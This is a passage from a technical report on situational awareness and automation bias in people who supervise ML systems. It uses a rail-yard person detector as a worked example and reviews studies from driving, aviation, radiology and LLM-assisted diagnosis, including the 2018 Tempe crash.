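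Of the drivers who crashed, 95 per cent said afterwards that they had expected the automation to act, and 77 per cent said they had not realised that they needed to act, or had realised it too late. In Endsley's terms, these answers suggest that perception mostly succeeded and projection failed, because the drivers saw the object and predicted that the car would avoid it. One could also place the failure at comprehension, since they did not understand that they had to deal with the object themselves. Either way, they misunderstood what the automation could do, although somebody had explained its limits to them half an hour earlier.

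The drivers' perception was imperfect. About 70 per cent of those who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road during the preceding half hour, and as a group the drivers who crashed showed surprise later than the others. Of the 76 drivers, 46 reported high trust that the automation would handle the situation, and all 21 who crashed were among them. But drivers rated their trust afterwards, and a crash may have changed how they remembered their expectations. Pipkorn and colleagues treat the link as an association, not a cause.

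The result for hands on the wheel is also less certain than it looks. With groups of 30 and 46, a rough 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a crash rate 17 percentage points lower with the hands-on rule to one 25 points higher, so the rule could still have a useful benefit. Pipkorn and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which a hands-on rule did help, when drivers had ignored reminders and the car silently drifted out of its lane. Because all 76 drivers used the automation, it is unknown how many would have hit the object while driving themselves.

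The experiment still rules out using eyes on the road and hands on the wheel as evidence that a person is ready to intervene. Designers like these measures because they are easy to take. An eye tracker in the yard's control room could likewise confirm that the operator was looking straight at a kneeling worker while the operator, instead of intervening, waited for the locomotive to brake.

### Taking over after a period of supervision

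*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026) compared people driving a simulator themselves with people supervising a simulated car that steered and controlled its own speed. (Level 2 here is a carmakers' grade, unrelated to EASA's Level 2.) In all three events where the hazard developed, the supervisors made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later than the manual drivers, with less time left before a collision. Most of the manual drivers acted before they were forced to.

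The two groups differed much less in when they first looked at the hazard. The only significant difference was for a pedestrian who ended up not stepping out. The researchers suspect it arose by chance, because up to that point the scene looked the same as when the pedestrian did step out. So the delay seems to occur mainly between seeing the hazard and acting on it, as it did on the Swedish track. However, nobody can be hurt in a simulator, so people may intervene more slowly there than on a road.

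One possible explanation, from Pipkorn and colleagues, is that drivers judge an approaching collision partly by how fast the object ahead grows in view, and those who expect the car to brake let the object grow larger before acting. In an older study they cite, adaptive cruise control, which normally keeps a safe distance, failed without warning as the car in front slowed. Its users braked later than drivers with ordinary cruise control, who had never expected the car to brake for them.

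In the study, the median driver with low trust began to steer 1.9 seconds before reaching the object, and the median driver with high trust 1.1 seconds before. Since the object came back into view about three seconds away, the first group took roughly one second to start steering and the second nearly two. Both groups had first shown surprise more than seven seconds before reaching the object, so most drivers had noticed something odd well before they acted. A requirement based only on the first glance would have made their reactions look better than they were.

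Most research on taking over control covers a different case, in which the automation detects its own limit and alerts the driver. These studies measure reaction time from the alert, so an analyst cannot use their figures for a silent failure, where the person must notice the problem unaided. The safety case for the yard therefore needs separate figures for responding to a fog warning and for noticing that the system has missed a worker.

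Designers sometimes choose not to alert the supervisor to a failure that the system could have reported. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was inattentive. According to *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications* (2023), the designers had chosen not to alert the safety driver when the vision system had trouble identifying a potential threat, and had not built the car to detect a distracted driver. The article attributes the death directly to these two decisions. That may be too strong, because an alert could still have come too late for a distracted person. But the safety driver needed to know that the vision system was having trouble, and no requirement obliged the car to report it.

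### Whether the term explains anything

When investigators write that a crew "lost situational awareness", they may be saying only that the crew made a mistake. Carsten and Vanderhaegen (2015), in *Situation awareness*, summarise the criticism that this reasoning is circular, because the loss of awareness is used to explain the error and the error is used as evidence of the loss. Flach (1995), in *Situation Awareness*, gave an early warning of this problem and accepted the term as a description of something worth studying, but not as a cause.

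Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) went further in *Human factors and folk models*. They argued that situational awareness, like their main example, complacency, is an everyday notion that replaces one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, and that no observation could prove such notions false. They recommended that researchers pay less attention to inferred states of mind and more to what people do. Dekker later objected on moral grounds that the term "situational awareness" belongs to a culture of blaming individuals for deficiencies in the system around them.

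Endsley rejects both objections. In the exchange that Carsten and Vanderhaegen introduce, Endsley replies that the concept has a theory behind it, differs from other concepts, helps designers find what is wrong with a system, and does not imply that the operator is to blame. In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings*, Endsley argues that the critics have misunderstood the model.

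Some evidence supports Endsley on the first point. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) combined 87 studies and found that awareness had a moderate positive association with task performance. The association should have been much stronger if researchers had only been relabelling good and bad performance as good and bad awareness. But the result also counts against using awareness as a substitute for performance, because a moderate association means that many people who are aware still perform badly.

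The charge of circularity applies most strongly to an investigator who works backwards from an accident, and much less to an engineer who writes down in advance what the operator must know and checks whether they know it before the outcome is known. The requirement "The operator shall be situationally aware" would deserve all of Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism, but "The operator shall know whether the detector has found the person ahead" is specific enough to test, because it can be found false in a particular case.

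A rival school, which includes Stanton and colleagues, describes situational awareness as knowledge spread across a whole system of people and devices, rather than held in one person's head. This knowledge must reach whichever of them needs it as a task unfolds. In their account of Air France flight 447, the cockpit systems lost awareness first, because they lacked the current airspeed, and the pilots lost it afterwards. *Broken components versus broken systems*, by Salmon, Walker and Stanton, concludes that systems, not people, lose situation awareness.

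This view is useful for finding requirements that an interview with the operator would miss. In the yard, the manager knows that a repair starts at seven, the track worker knows which coupling is stuck, and the detector's software holds a list of the people it has found. An analyst can ask who needs each piece of information and how it gets there. The track worker, for example, needs to know that a locomotive is coming, which calls for a horn or a light on the locomotive and would never appear in an analysis of the operator's screen. (EASA's Level 2B, which expects person and machine to share an understanding of the situation, rests on a similar idea.)

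The distributed view of situational awareness is a weaker basis for claiming credit for human action. If an analyst claims that the operator will brake for nine in ten of the detector's misses, the operator has to know about the danger in time, and it is not enough that the information existed somewhere in the yard.

### From decisions to requirements

Critics have also objected that nobody can list the contents of awareness, because the importance of information depends on the context. Goal-directed task analysis, Endsley's method, deals with this by specifying the context first. The analyst interviews experienced operators about their goals, divides the goals into smaller ones, and lists the decisions that each requires. For every decision, the analyst asks what the operator would ideally need to perceive, understand and anticipate. The analyst deliberately doesn't ask about the existing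 display, since it may not show what people need.

One goal in the yard is to move wagons without injuring anyone, and one decision this involves is whether to brake for a person ahead. The table gives an example of that decision with invented figures. Each item of information becomes a requirement that specifies content, accuracy and time.

| What the operator needs to know | Content | Accuracy | Timing |
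|---|---|---|---|
| Is anyone on or near the track? (perception) | Video of the track and two metres on either side | Operators can recognise a kneeling person 60 metres away | The picture is at most 0.3 seconds old |
| Has the detector found this person? (comprehension) | An outline around each person the detector has found | At most one outline in 1,000 appears around something else while leaving a nearby person unmarked | The outline appears when the person is at least 45 metres away |
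| Will the locomotive stop in time? (projection) | A line across the track where the locomotive would stop if it braked now | The true stopping point is never beyond the line and at most three metres short of it | The line moves at least twice a second |

The second row covers what the drivers in Sweden could not see, which was whether the automation had registered the obstacle. If an operator sees a worker without an outline on the screen, they have reason to doubt that the locomotive will brake. A weakness of this design is that people notice a missing mark less readily than a new one. The outlines may also encourage automation bias, with operators looking for outlines instead of people.

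The row also changes the requirement for the ML component. The locomotive only has to find a person between 25 and 22 metres away to brake in time by itself, but to let the operator check on it, the detector has to find most people by 45 metres, where they take up far fewer pixels. If the detector cannot reach that range, the outline will often appear too late to help, and the operator will learn to ignore its absence. A team that derived the detector's requirements from braking distance alone would not discover this conflict until someone tested the display.

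The requirement on the stopping line is deliberately stricter about drawing the line too close than too far ahead, because a line that is too close leads the operator to believe there is room when there is none, while one that is too far ahead makes the operator brake a little early. Wet rails and heavy wagons lengthen the stopping distance, so the requirements also state that the software must have data on the train's weight and the state of the track.

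ML components can also help with projection, which people find hard when a process is fast or invisible. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes an aid for operators who supervise the refuelling of ships with compressed hydrogen. Existing sensors show only the current concentration, and a physical simulation of a leak takes hours. The aid estimates the size of a leak from the first sensor readings and forecasts within seconds how the gas will spread, with confidence bounds. An independent emergency shutdown, which does not use machine learning, still triggers when the gas is concentrated enough to burn.

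The forecasts of hydrogen concentration had an average error of about 0.018, close to the sensors' precision of 0.01. The forecasts' content and timing suit the operator's decision, but their accuracy is harder to judge. Hydrogen becomes flammable at 4 per cent in air. If the errors are volume fractions, 0.018 is nearly half that limit. An operator who sees a forecast of 3 per cent then cannot be confident that the concentration will stay below 4 per cent, and so needs the confidence bounds as much as the forecast. Flehmig and colleagues also used data from releases in an open-ended rectangular channel because they knew of no open dataset from inside a ship.

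Goal-directed task analysis depends on finding people who know the work. For a new machine there may be no such people, and an experienced driver consulted about remote operation may ask for the feel of the brakes, which a remote operator cannot have. The analysis can also identify more information than a screen can usefully show. Stanton and colleagues cite evidence that experts have a simpler picture of a situation than beginners do, so a display that meets every requirement from the analysis could be worse than one that meets only the few the decision depends on.

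### A time budget for a handover

The timing column needs a calculation behind it. In a handover, the machine recognises that it cannot do its part and passes the decision to a person. Everything that follows has to happen before the locomotive reaches the danger:

*D* ≥ *v* × (detection + alert + reorientation + decision + action) + stopping distance

*D* is the distance at which the ML component can first recognise the problem, *v* is the speed, and the terms in brackets are times.

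Suppose low sun makes a stretch of track unreadable, and the component can recognise this from 65 metres away. The operator has to stop the locomotive, which is moving at 2.8 metres a second, before it reaches the stretch. The table compares an operator who watches one locomotive with an operator who supervises six and first has to find the right picture. All times are illustrative.

| Step | One locomotive | Six locomotives |
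|---|---|---|
| Detection: the component confirms the problem over several images | 1 s | 1 s |
| Alert: the message reaches the operator's screen | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Reorientation: the operator looks, finds the place and understands the problem | 4 s | 12 s |
| Decision: the operator chooses to stop | 2 s | 2 s |
| Action: the operator presses the button and the command arrives | 1 s | 1 s |
| Total time before braking | 8.5 s | 16.5 s |
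| Distance covered in that time | 24 m | 46 m |
| Stopping distance, including one second before the brakes bite | 22 m | 22 m |
| Distance needed | 46 m | 68 m |
| Distance available | 65 m | 65 m |

In both cases the mark appears on the screen when the stretch is about 61 metres away, which meets the 60-metre requirement from the hazard analysis. The locomotive stops with 19 metres to spare when the operator has one locomotive, but three metres too late when the operator has six. The display requirement was correct for a certain number of locomotives per person, but it did not state that condition.

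Even these figures are too optimistic if they are averages, because half of all handovers would take longer. The budget should use the times of slow operators on bad days. Startle, the brief disruption of thinking after a sudden and unexpected event, can make a response very slow. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) says that it usually lasts about 20 seconds in pilots. An operator in a quiet control room may recover sooner, but if reorientation took 20 seconds, the locomotive would need 90 metres.

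The yard's owner could close the gap by limiting the locomotive to 7.5 km/h. It would then need only 64 metres, even with the 20-second reorientation, but that leaves almost no margin. A better camera might recognise glare from further away. An alert that opens the right picture and highlights the unreadable stretch would shorten reorientation, which takes up by far the largest part of the distance. The most robust solution is an automatic stop before the unchecked stretch. A slow operator then delays the train but endangers nobody, so the safety case doesn't have to assume a quick response.

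None of this helps when the detector misses someone, because the first two steps never happen. An operator who waits for the locomotive to brake still has only about a second. The drivers in Sweden, who were already looking at the obstacle, typically took one to two seconds to start steering. Pressing a button is simpler than steering round a car, but a video delay would offset much of that advantage, so on these figures most operators would be too late.

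The outlines let the operator start earlier. At 45 metres, about eight seconds remain before it is too late to brake. If deciding and acting take three seconds, five are left to notice that a worker has no outline. An operator watching one track could plausibly notice in that time, but one who is looking at another locomotive has no realistic chance.

### Measuring awareness

A requirement about what the operator knows needs a way to check what they know. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, found 38 tools for measuring situational awareness, most of which have little evidence that they measure what they are supposed to.

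The best-supported tool is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), also developed by Endsley. The researcher freezes a simulation at an unexpected moment, hides the displays and asks questions that have a right answer. Questions for the yard might be "Is anyone within two metres of the track?", "Has the detector found them?" and "Where would the locomotive stop?", one for each level of situation awareness. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* adds that the questions should be clear, concern only what matters to the operator, and come at random times instead of all at the end. The method is difficult to use on real roads because researchers cannot freeze the traffic.

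In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the researcher asks questions without pausing the work or hiding the displays, and usually records how long the answers take. This suits a working control room better than freezing the task. But a question such as "Has the detector found the person by the wagon?" can direct the operator's attention to a worker they had overlooked, and answering it adds to their workload.

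*Measuring Situation Awareness* reports that SAGAT was more sensitive than real-time questions and better at predicting performance. However, all the evidence it presents for SAGAT's validity comes from one author's reviews, and it repeats a warning that selecting results by statistical significance can exaggerate how well a measure predicts performance. Endsley, who invented SAGAT, compared it with SPAM in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (2021). Her comparison may still be right, but a regulator might reasonably want an independent one.

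An easier method is self-rating, in which operators fill in a scale after the task to say how well they understood the situation. But people cannot report what they failed to notice. A driver who wrongly expects the car to brake has no reason to report poor awareness before the crash, and the crash will influence any rating given afterwards. Such ratings can help designers compare two displays in an early trial, but they cannot support a pass criterion.

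Eye tracking is more promising, since the work on remotely controlled cars cites a finding that where people look predicts their SAGAT scores. If an operator never looked at the worker, eye tracking can show this, and the operator could hardly have been aware of the worker. But a recorded look does not prove awareness, as the Swedish drivers demonstrated.

Good performance does not prove awareness, although it seems the most direct evidence because the track worker's safety depends on whether the operator brakes. Stanton and colleagues quote an observation from the 1990s that a pilot can perform well under automation with very little awareness, because the automation is doing the work. A yard operator could likewise work a month of faultless shifts without understanding anything on the screen. Performance is evidence of awareness only when the machine fails and the outcome depends on the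 operator.

A pass criterion for the yard could therefore combine SAGAT questions with timed braking, both tested in a simulator using scenes where the detector has missed someone. One part might read: "When the simulation freezes with an undetected person 30 to 45 metres ahead, the operator shall state, in at least 95 per cent of cases, that the detector has not found the person. The test shall demonstrate this rate with 95 per cent confidence." If every answer were correct, the tester would need 59 independent answers to show this. Three answers from each of 20 operators would not quite be enough, because answers from the same person tend to be similar and so are not fully independent.

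The second part would require the operator to brake within eight seconds of the person reaching the 45-metre point. Only this part can justify credit for human action, but the answers to the questions help explain a failure. If operators know that the detector has missed the worker and still brake too late, the designers should look at the button, the video delay or the instructions. If operators saw the worker but thought the detector had detected the worker too, the outlines do not show clearly enough whom the detector has missed.

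## Automation bias as a source of requirements

An operator who watches for missing outlines instead of watching for people is substituting the detector's output for their own checking. This automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the machine gives no alarm, even though other evidence shows that they should. For example, the yard operator lets the locomotive roll towards a visible worker because the detector has not reacted. In an error of commission, the person follows a wrong output despite contrary evidence. For example, the operator restarts a stopped locomotive because the display no longer shows anyone on the track, even though the video shows a pair of legs behind a buffer.

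Neither error counts as automation bias unless the person could have known better. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, give the example of a pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction. The pilot is biased if the flight instruments visibly contradict the instruction, but not if nothing in the cockpit does. By the same test, an operator who fails to brake for a worker completely hidden by glare is not biased. Jovchevski and colleagues also exclude errors that come from an unreasonable workload. If an operator has six video pictures to check and only has time for four, the problem is the yard owner's staffing.

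Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which a person never consults the contradictory evidence, from strong automation bias, in which the person knows about the evidence and follows the machine anyway. A larger video picture might help an operator who does not look, but would do little for one who sees the legs and assumes that the detector is right.

Complacency is monitoring a machine less than the task requires because the machine usually works. It can last for months without causing an error, and AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare research, notes that people monitor worst when the system is highly reliable. Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour, so an operator can distrust a machine and still rely on it for lack of time. Reliance is justified when it matches how dependable the machine is in the current conditions. Trust calibration means bringing people's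 trust into line with that dependability.

Researchers disagree about the cause of automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) attributed both complacency and automation bias to too much trust. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who ran some of the first experiments, attributed the bias mainly to people's habit of saving mental effort. If trust is the cause, people need better information about the machine's limits, and if effort is the cause, they need an easier way to check. Jovchevski and colleagues describe evidence for both. In early work by Skitka's team, where the contradictory information was in plain view, people who believed that computers make better decisions were much more likely to follow a wrong recommendation. This belief mattered much less in a later experiment, and the team thought that vigilance and effort matter more when information is harder to get.

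### When not checking is reasonable

Suppose a detector is right 999 times in 1,000 and each check takes the operator ten seconds. Let *p* be the probability that the machine is wrong, *r* the probability that a check reveals the error, *H* the harm the error would do and *c* the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile when:

*p* × *r* × *H* > *c*.

If a ten-second check always reveals the error, it is worthwhile only when the error would do more harm than losing 10,000 seconds of work, or nearly three hours. An operator who skips the check is behaving sensibly if the machine sorts empty wagons by destination and a mistake wastes an hour of work. The check is easily worthwhile if the machine looks for people on the track and half of its misses end in serious injury.

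The operator's own experience suggests that checking the detector is unnecessary. In the yard, a locomotive encounters a person on the track once in 100 operating hours, so this detector would miss someone once in 100,000 hours. An operator who works 2,000 hours a year with one locomotive would see one miss in 50 years. Each check also takes the operator effort, while the person harmed by a miss is the track worker.

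Whether this operator is biased depends partly on what "bias" means. Some philosophers use the word neutrally for any assumption that narrows down the possibilities, and consider such assumptions indispensable. On this view, the operator is just being efficient. But an owner who accepts this view cannot count on the operator's checks in the safety case. The machine must then meet the limit of one failed stop in 5,000 encounters without the operator's help, and a detector that misses one person in 1,000 is not reliable enough to do so.

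Other philosophers define a bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm. The operator's job is to watch the track, so habitually failing to watch it is a bias even if each lapse is understandable. An owner who takes this view has to provide the time, staff and practice that keep people checking, and show that people do check.

The detector is probably less dependable in some conditions than in others, which both answers ignore. If one encounter in 100 happens in low sun, a detector that misses one person in ten in low sun and nobody otherwise is still right 999 times in 1,000. The operator is justified in relying on it in clear light but not in low sun. The display should therefore warn the operator when conditions are bad, as the hazard analysis already requires, so that the operator checks when checking is most useful. This is the best of the three designs because it requires the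 least vigilance, but it works only for weaknesses that the developers know about.

### The early experiments

In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer aid. As Aviation Today (2000) describes it, 80 students flew a basic flight simulator, half of them with the aid. The researchers told all the students that the gauges were completely reliable, and told those with the aid that it was highly reliable but not infallible. When the aid failed to report an event that the gauges showed, its users missed the event about 41 per cent of the time, while students who had only the gauges missed 3 per cent of the same events. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, its users followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

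The figures for missed events are strong evidence of bias, because both groups faced the same events and differed only in whether they had the aid. The 65 per cent figure has no such comparison, because the students without the aid never received a wrong instruction.

Professional pilots also made errors of commission. In simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, although the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of an engine fire. Afterwards, the pilots said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In a 1992 experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues cite, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters of the pilots who used it did so, compared with a quarter of those who used a traditional checklist. The automation therefore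 accounts for about 50 percentage points of the errors, and the other 25 would probably have happened without it.

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this work in 2010 and, as Siddique summarises it, traced complacency and bias to basic mechanisms of attention rather than carelessness. They found that bias tends to be stronger when a machine recommends a specific action than when it only supports the person's analysis, and stronger when the machine does not show how certain it is in each case. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera found automation bias even in people who had only one task, such as reading heart traces, so an operator with a single locomotive is at risk too.

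*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known medical experiment on automation bias, from 2023. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Mammograms rated correctly when it was wrong |
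|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers invented the suggestions and made nearly a third of the later ones wrong, so these figures do not predict how often a real product would mislead radiologists. If the locomotive stops for everyone during its first months, much as the first ten suggestions were all correct, operators in the yard will have learned to rely on the detector long before it misses anyone.

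### Doctors with wrong advice from language models

Randomised trials have since tested doctors using language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

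Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the whole loss came from the three flawed cases, it averaged 28 points on each. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on physicians who read the bad advice was probably larger. However, no group worked without AI, so the trial does not show whether the physicians would have done better alone.

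*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) compared doctors' diagnoses with and without AI suggestions. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant followed every consultation and produced diagnoses, but the doctor could not see them in a randomly chosen subset. Overall, the doctors' lists of up to three diagnoses included a correct one in 74.6 per cent of consultations when they could see the assistant's diagnoses and 62.3 per cent when they could not.

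When the assistant was wrong, doctors who saw its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8 per cent of consultations, compared with 38.8 per cent for doctors who could not see it. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance. Counting only how often doctors agreed with a wrong suggestion would have put the bias at 56 per cent, even though more than two-thirds of those errors would have happened without the suggestion. Doctors often get the same cases wrong as the assistant does, which also affects how often the two fail together.

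*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a much lower figure. Medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. Wrong advice overturned a correct first judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent. The rate must be higher among cases where bias was possible, because the 560 include assessments in which the advice was right or the expert was already wrong. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

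There is some evidence against automation bias in everyday practice. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not, and concluded that the doctors were not simply adopting its assessments. This is reassuring about routine use, but comparing whole sets of notes could easily miss a few cases in which doctors followed a wrong assessment, which are the cases that matter for safety.

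### Experience, training and accountability

Experience partly protected the radiologists, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* likewise reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI outputs more often. Among pilots, a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues found the opposite, with experienced pilots more prone to errors of omission. This may be because radiologists' experience comes from reading mammograms, whereas pilots' experience also includes thousands of hours in which the automation worked. A safety case for the yard should therefore not assume that senior operators catch more of the detector's misses. A former train driver who is new to the detector might do better than somebody who has supervised it for five years.

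Warnings and courses have not been enough to prevent automation bias. The students in the 1999 study knew that the aid could fail, and the physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training. The course may still have reduced the bias, but the trial could not test this because every physician had taken it. People can also lose the skill of checking over months of supervising.

Accountability can reduce automation bias, depending on what people are accountable for. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less automation bias among participants who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists accountability among the factors that appear to affect the strength of the bias. If the yard's manager judges operators by the number of wagons they move per hour, the operators are accountable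 for speed, and the experiment gives no reason to expect them to check more.

### The Tempe crash

The safety driver in the 2018 Uber crash was accountable under criminal law, but this did not prevent the accident. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March, an Uber test car in automated mode hit Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB, the road was dry and had street lighting. Bus & Motorcoach News reports from the investigation that the car's system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.

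A camera inside the car showed the driver looking down for an extended period, towards where she had put her phone. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, she told investigators that she had been monitoring the self-driving system's interface and had not used her phones before the crash. The authorities later said that she had been streaming a television show. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, as NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports.

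The crash fits four explanations, and each suggests a different change to the design.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | What it doesn't explain or show | Change it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | The car gave no alert, the driver did not act, and a look at the road would have revealed the danger | Someone watching a show may not be using the car's silence as information at all | Alert the driver when the system cannot classify something in its path |
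| Complacency | The driver looked away for long periods while the car drove | Whether earlier uneventful trips caused this | Track the driver's gaze and stop the car safely if it stays off the road |
| Distraction | The phone and the streamed show | Why the driver felt able to watch it | Lock phones away during tests |
| Poor organisation | Uber had one driver in each car, no formal safety plan and weak oversight of its drivers | Why this driver looked away on this trip | Put a second person in the car and review the recordings |

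Distraction best describes the final seconds, and complacency plausibly explains why looking away felt safe to the driver. Automation bias fits least well, unless she really was reading the interface. In that case she was relying on the machine's display instead of watching the road, which is close to a textbook example of automation bias.

Uber had the most opportunities to prevent the death. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had reduced its test crews from two people to one less than five months before the crash, while other companies, such as Cruise, used two. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019) gives the driver's failure to monitor the road and the automated system as the probable cause. According to Newsday, the contributing factors included Uber's inadequate safety procedures and ineffective oversight of its drivers,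 Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk.

The four changes are compatible, so an engineer does not have to choose one explanation. An analyst should not use the Tempe crash to estimate how common automation bias is, because a driver who was watching television might have missed Herzberg in an ordinary car too.

The timing suggests that an alert could have helped. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg. If the car had alerted its driver when it first detected Herzberg, a driver who responded within a second and a half would have started braking at about the same time. A driver looking at a phone might well take longer. But if the car gave an alert for every object it had not yet classified, the alerts would be constant and drivers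 would learn to ignore them.

### Relying too little

Under-reliance, or ignoring a machine when it is right, can cause as much harm as following one that is wrong. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), false alarms often cause under-reliance. Other research describes "algorithm aversion", in which people reject an algorithm's advice after seeing it make a mistake, even though it performs better than they do.

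Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both kinds of error in one experiment. Forty-six physicians in dermatology answered 16 questions each. They then saw a language model's answers, with citations, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

| Situation | Cases | What physicians did | Cases in which they relied wrongly |
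|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right | 171 | Adopted the model's answer in 110 (64%) | 61 (too little reliance) |
| Physician right, model wrong | 48 | Kept their own answer in 31 (65%) | 17 (too much reliance) |

The two percentages are almost equal, but under-reliance led to more than three times as many wrong answers because the model was right more often than wrong. General scepticism would therefore have made the physicians less accurate. If they had followed all the model's advice a quarter less often, they would have avoided about four errors and made about 28 new ones. A countermeasure has to help people tell good outputs from bad ones, and a test of it has to measure both kinds of error.

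In the yard, the two errors have unequal consequences. An operator who distrusts the detector and brakes too often mostly wastes time. Under-reliance becomes dangerous when the detector has correctly stopped for a worker the operator cannot see, and the operator, used to needless stops, releases the brake.

### Countermeasures

Asking people to judge before they see the machine's output reduces over-reliance, according to the research that *Trusting the Tool* summarises. Some over-reliance remains, however. In 17 cases, Chanda's physicians wrote down the correct answer and then gave it up after seeing the machine's advice. Experts assessing tumour cells did the same in 38 cases. Neither experiment had a group that saw the advice immediately, so they do not show how much answering first helped. Answering first also takes time, so it is practical when a locomotive has stopped but not when it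 is moving and there is only one second left to act.

Showing how confident a model is in each case can help people doubt the right outputs. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, with 72 physicians trained in AI. All of them diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice for three cases contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. Their diagnostic reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half's (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

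The researchers calculated the traffic light from the ratings of three different language models. Other models may easily spot a planted error but miss one that all the models tend to make. A second detector in the yard would have the same problem if it used the same cameras, because low sun would blind both detectors and the light would stay green. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light only together, so either one may account for the improvement.

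Explanations that let people inspect the machine's reasons have had mixed results as a remedy for automation bias. In a 2023 randomised study cited in *AI Consilium* (2026), Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians systematically biased AI recommendations. The clinicians became less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

The format of an explanation can also worsen automation bias. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 101 US radiologists into four groups, each of which diagnosed the same 20 cases. One group worked alone. The others saw either a GPT-4 diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of its five most likely diagnoses with short reasons, or its step-by-step reasoning. Doctors often use lists of alternatives to avoid settling on one answer too early,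 but when GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists who saw its list still gave that diagnosis in 63 to 80 per cent of cases, compared with 25 to 31 per cent for those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those who worked alone. Better advice may explain part of this gain, because GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75 per cent when it gave a plain diagnosis. The advantage remained after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for such differences. It disappeared when they included only cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, though this left few informative cases. The study also used GPT-4, which is several generations old.

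Citations had a similar double effect on the physicians in Chanda's study. When the model was wrong, physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases where no citation seemed to support the model's answer, but in only 8 of 23 where one did. The citations may not be the whole cause, since the physicians judged the support themselves and may have found it in cases where the wrong answer was already plausible.

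*Trusting the Tool* cites a finding that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the machine's output is easy compared with solving the task alone, which accounts for part of this pattern. An outline on the yard display meets this condition because the operator can see at a glance whether it contains a person. A coloured map of the pixels that influenced the detector does not, because the operator would still have to search the picture for people. Neither helps when the detector has missed someone, because there is then no detection to explain.

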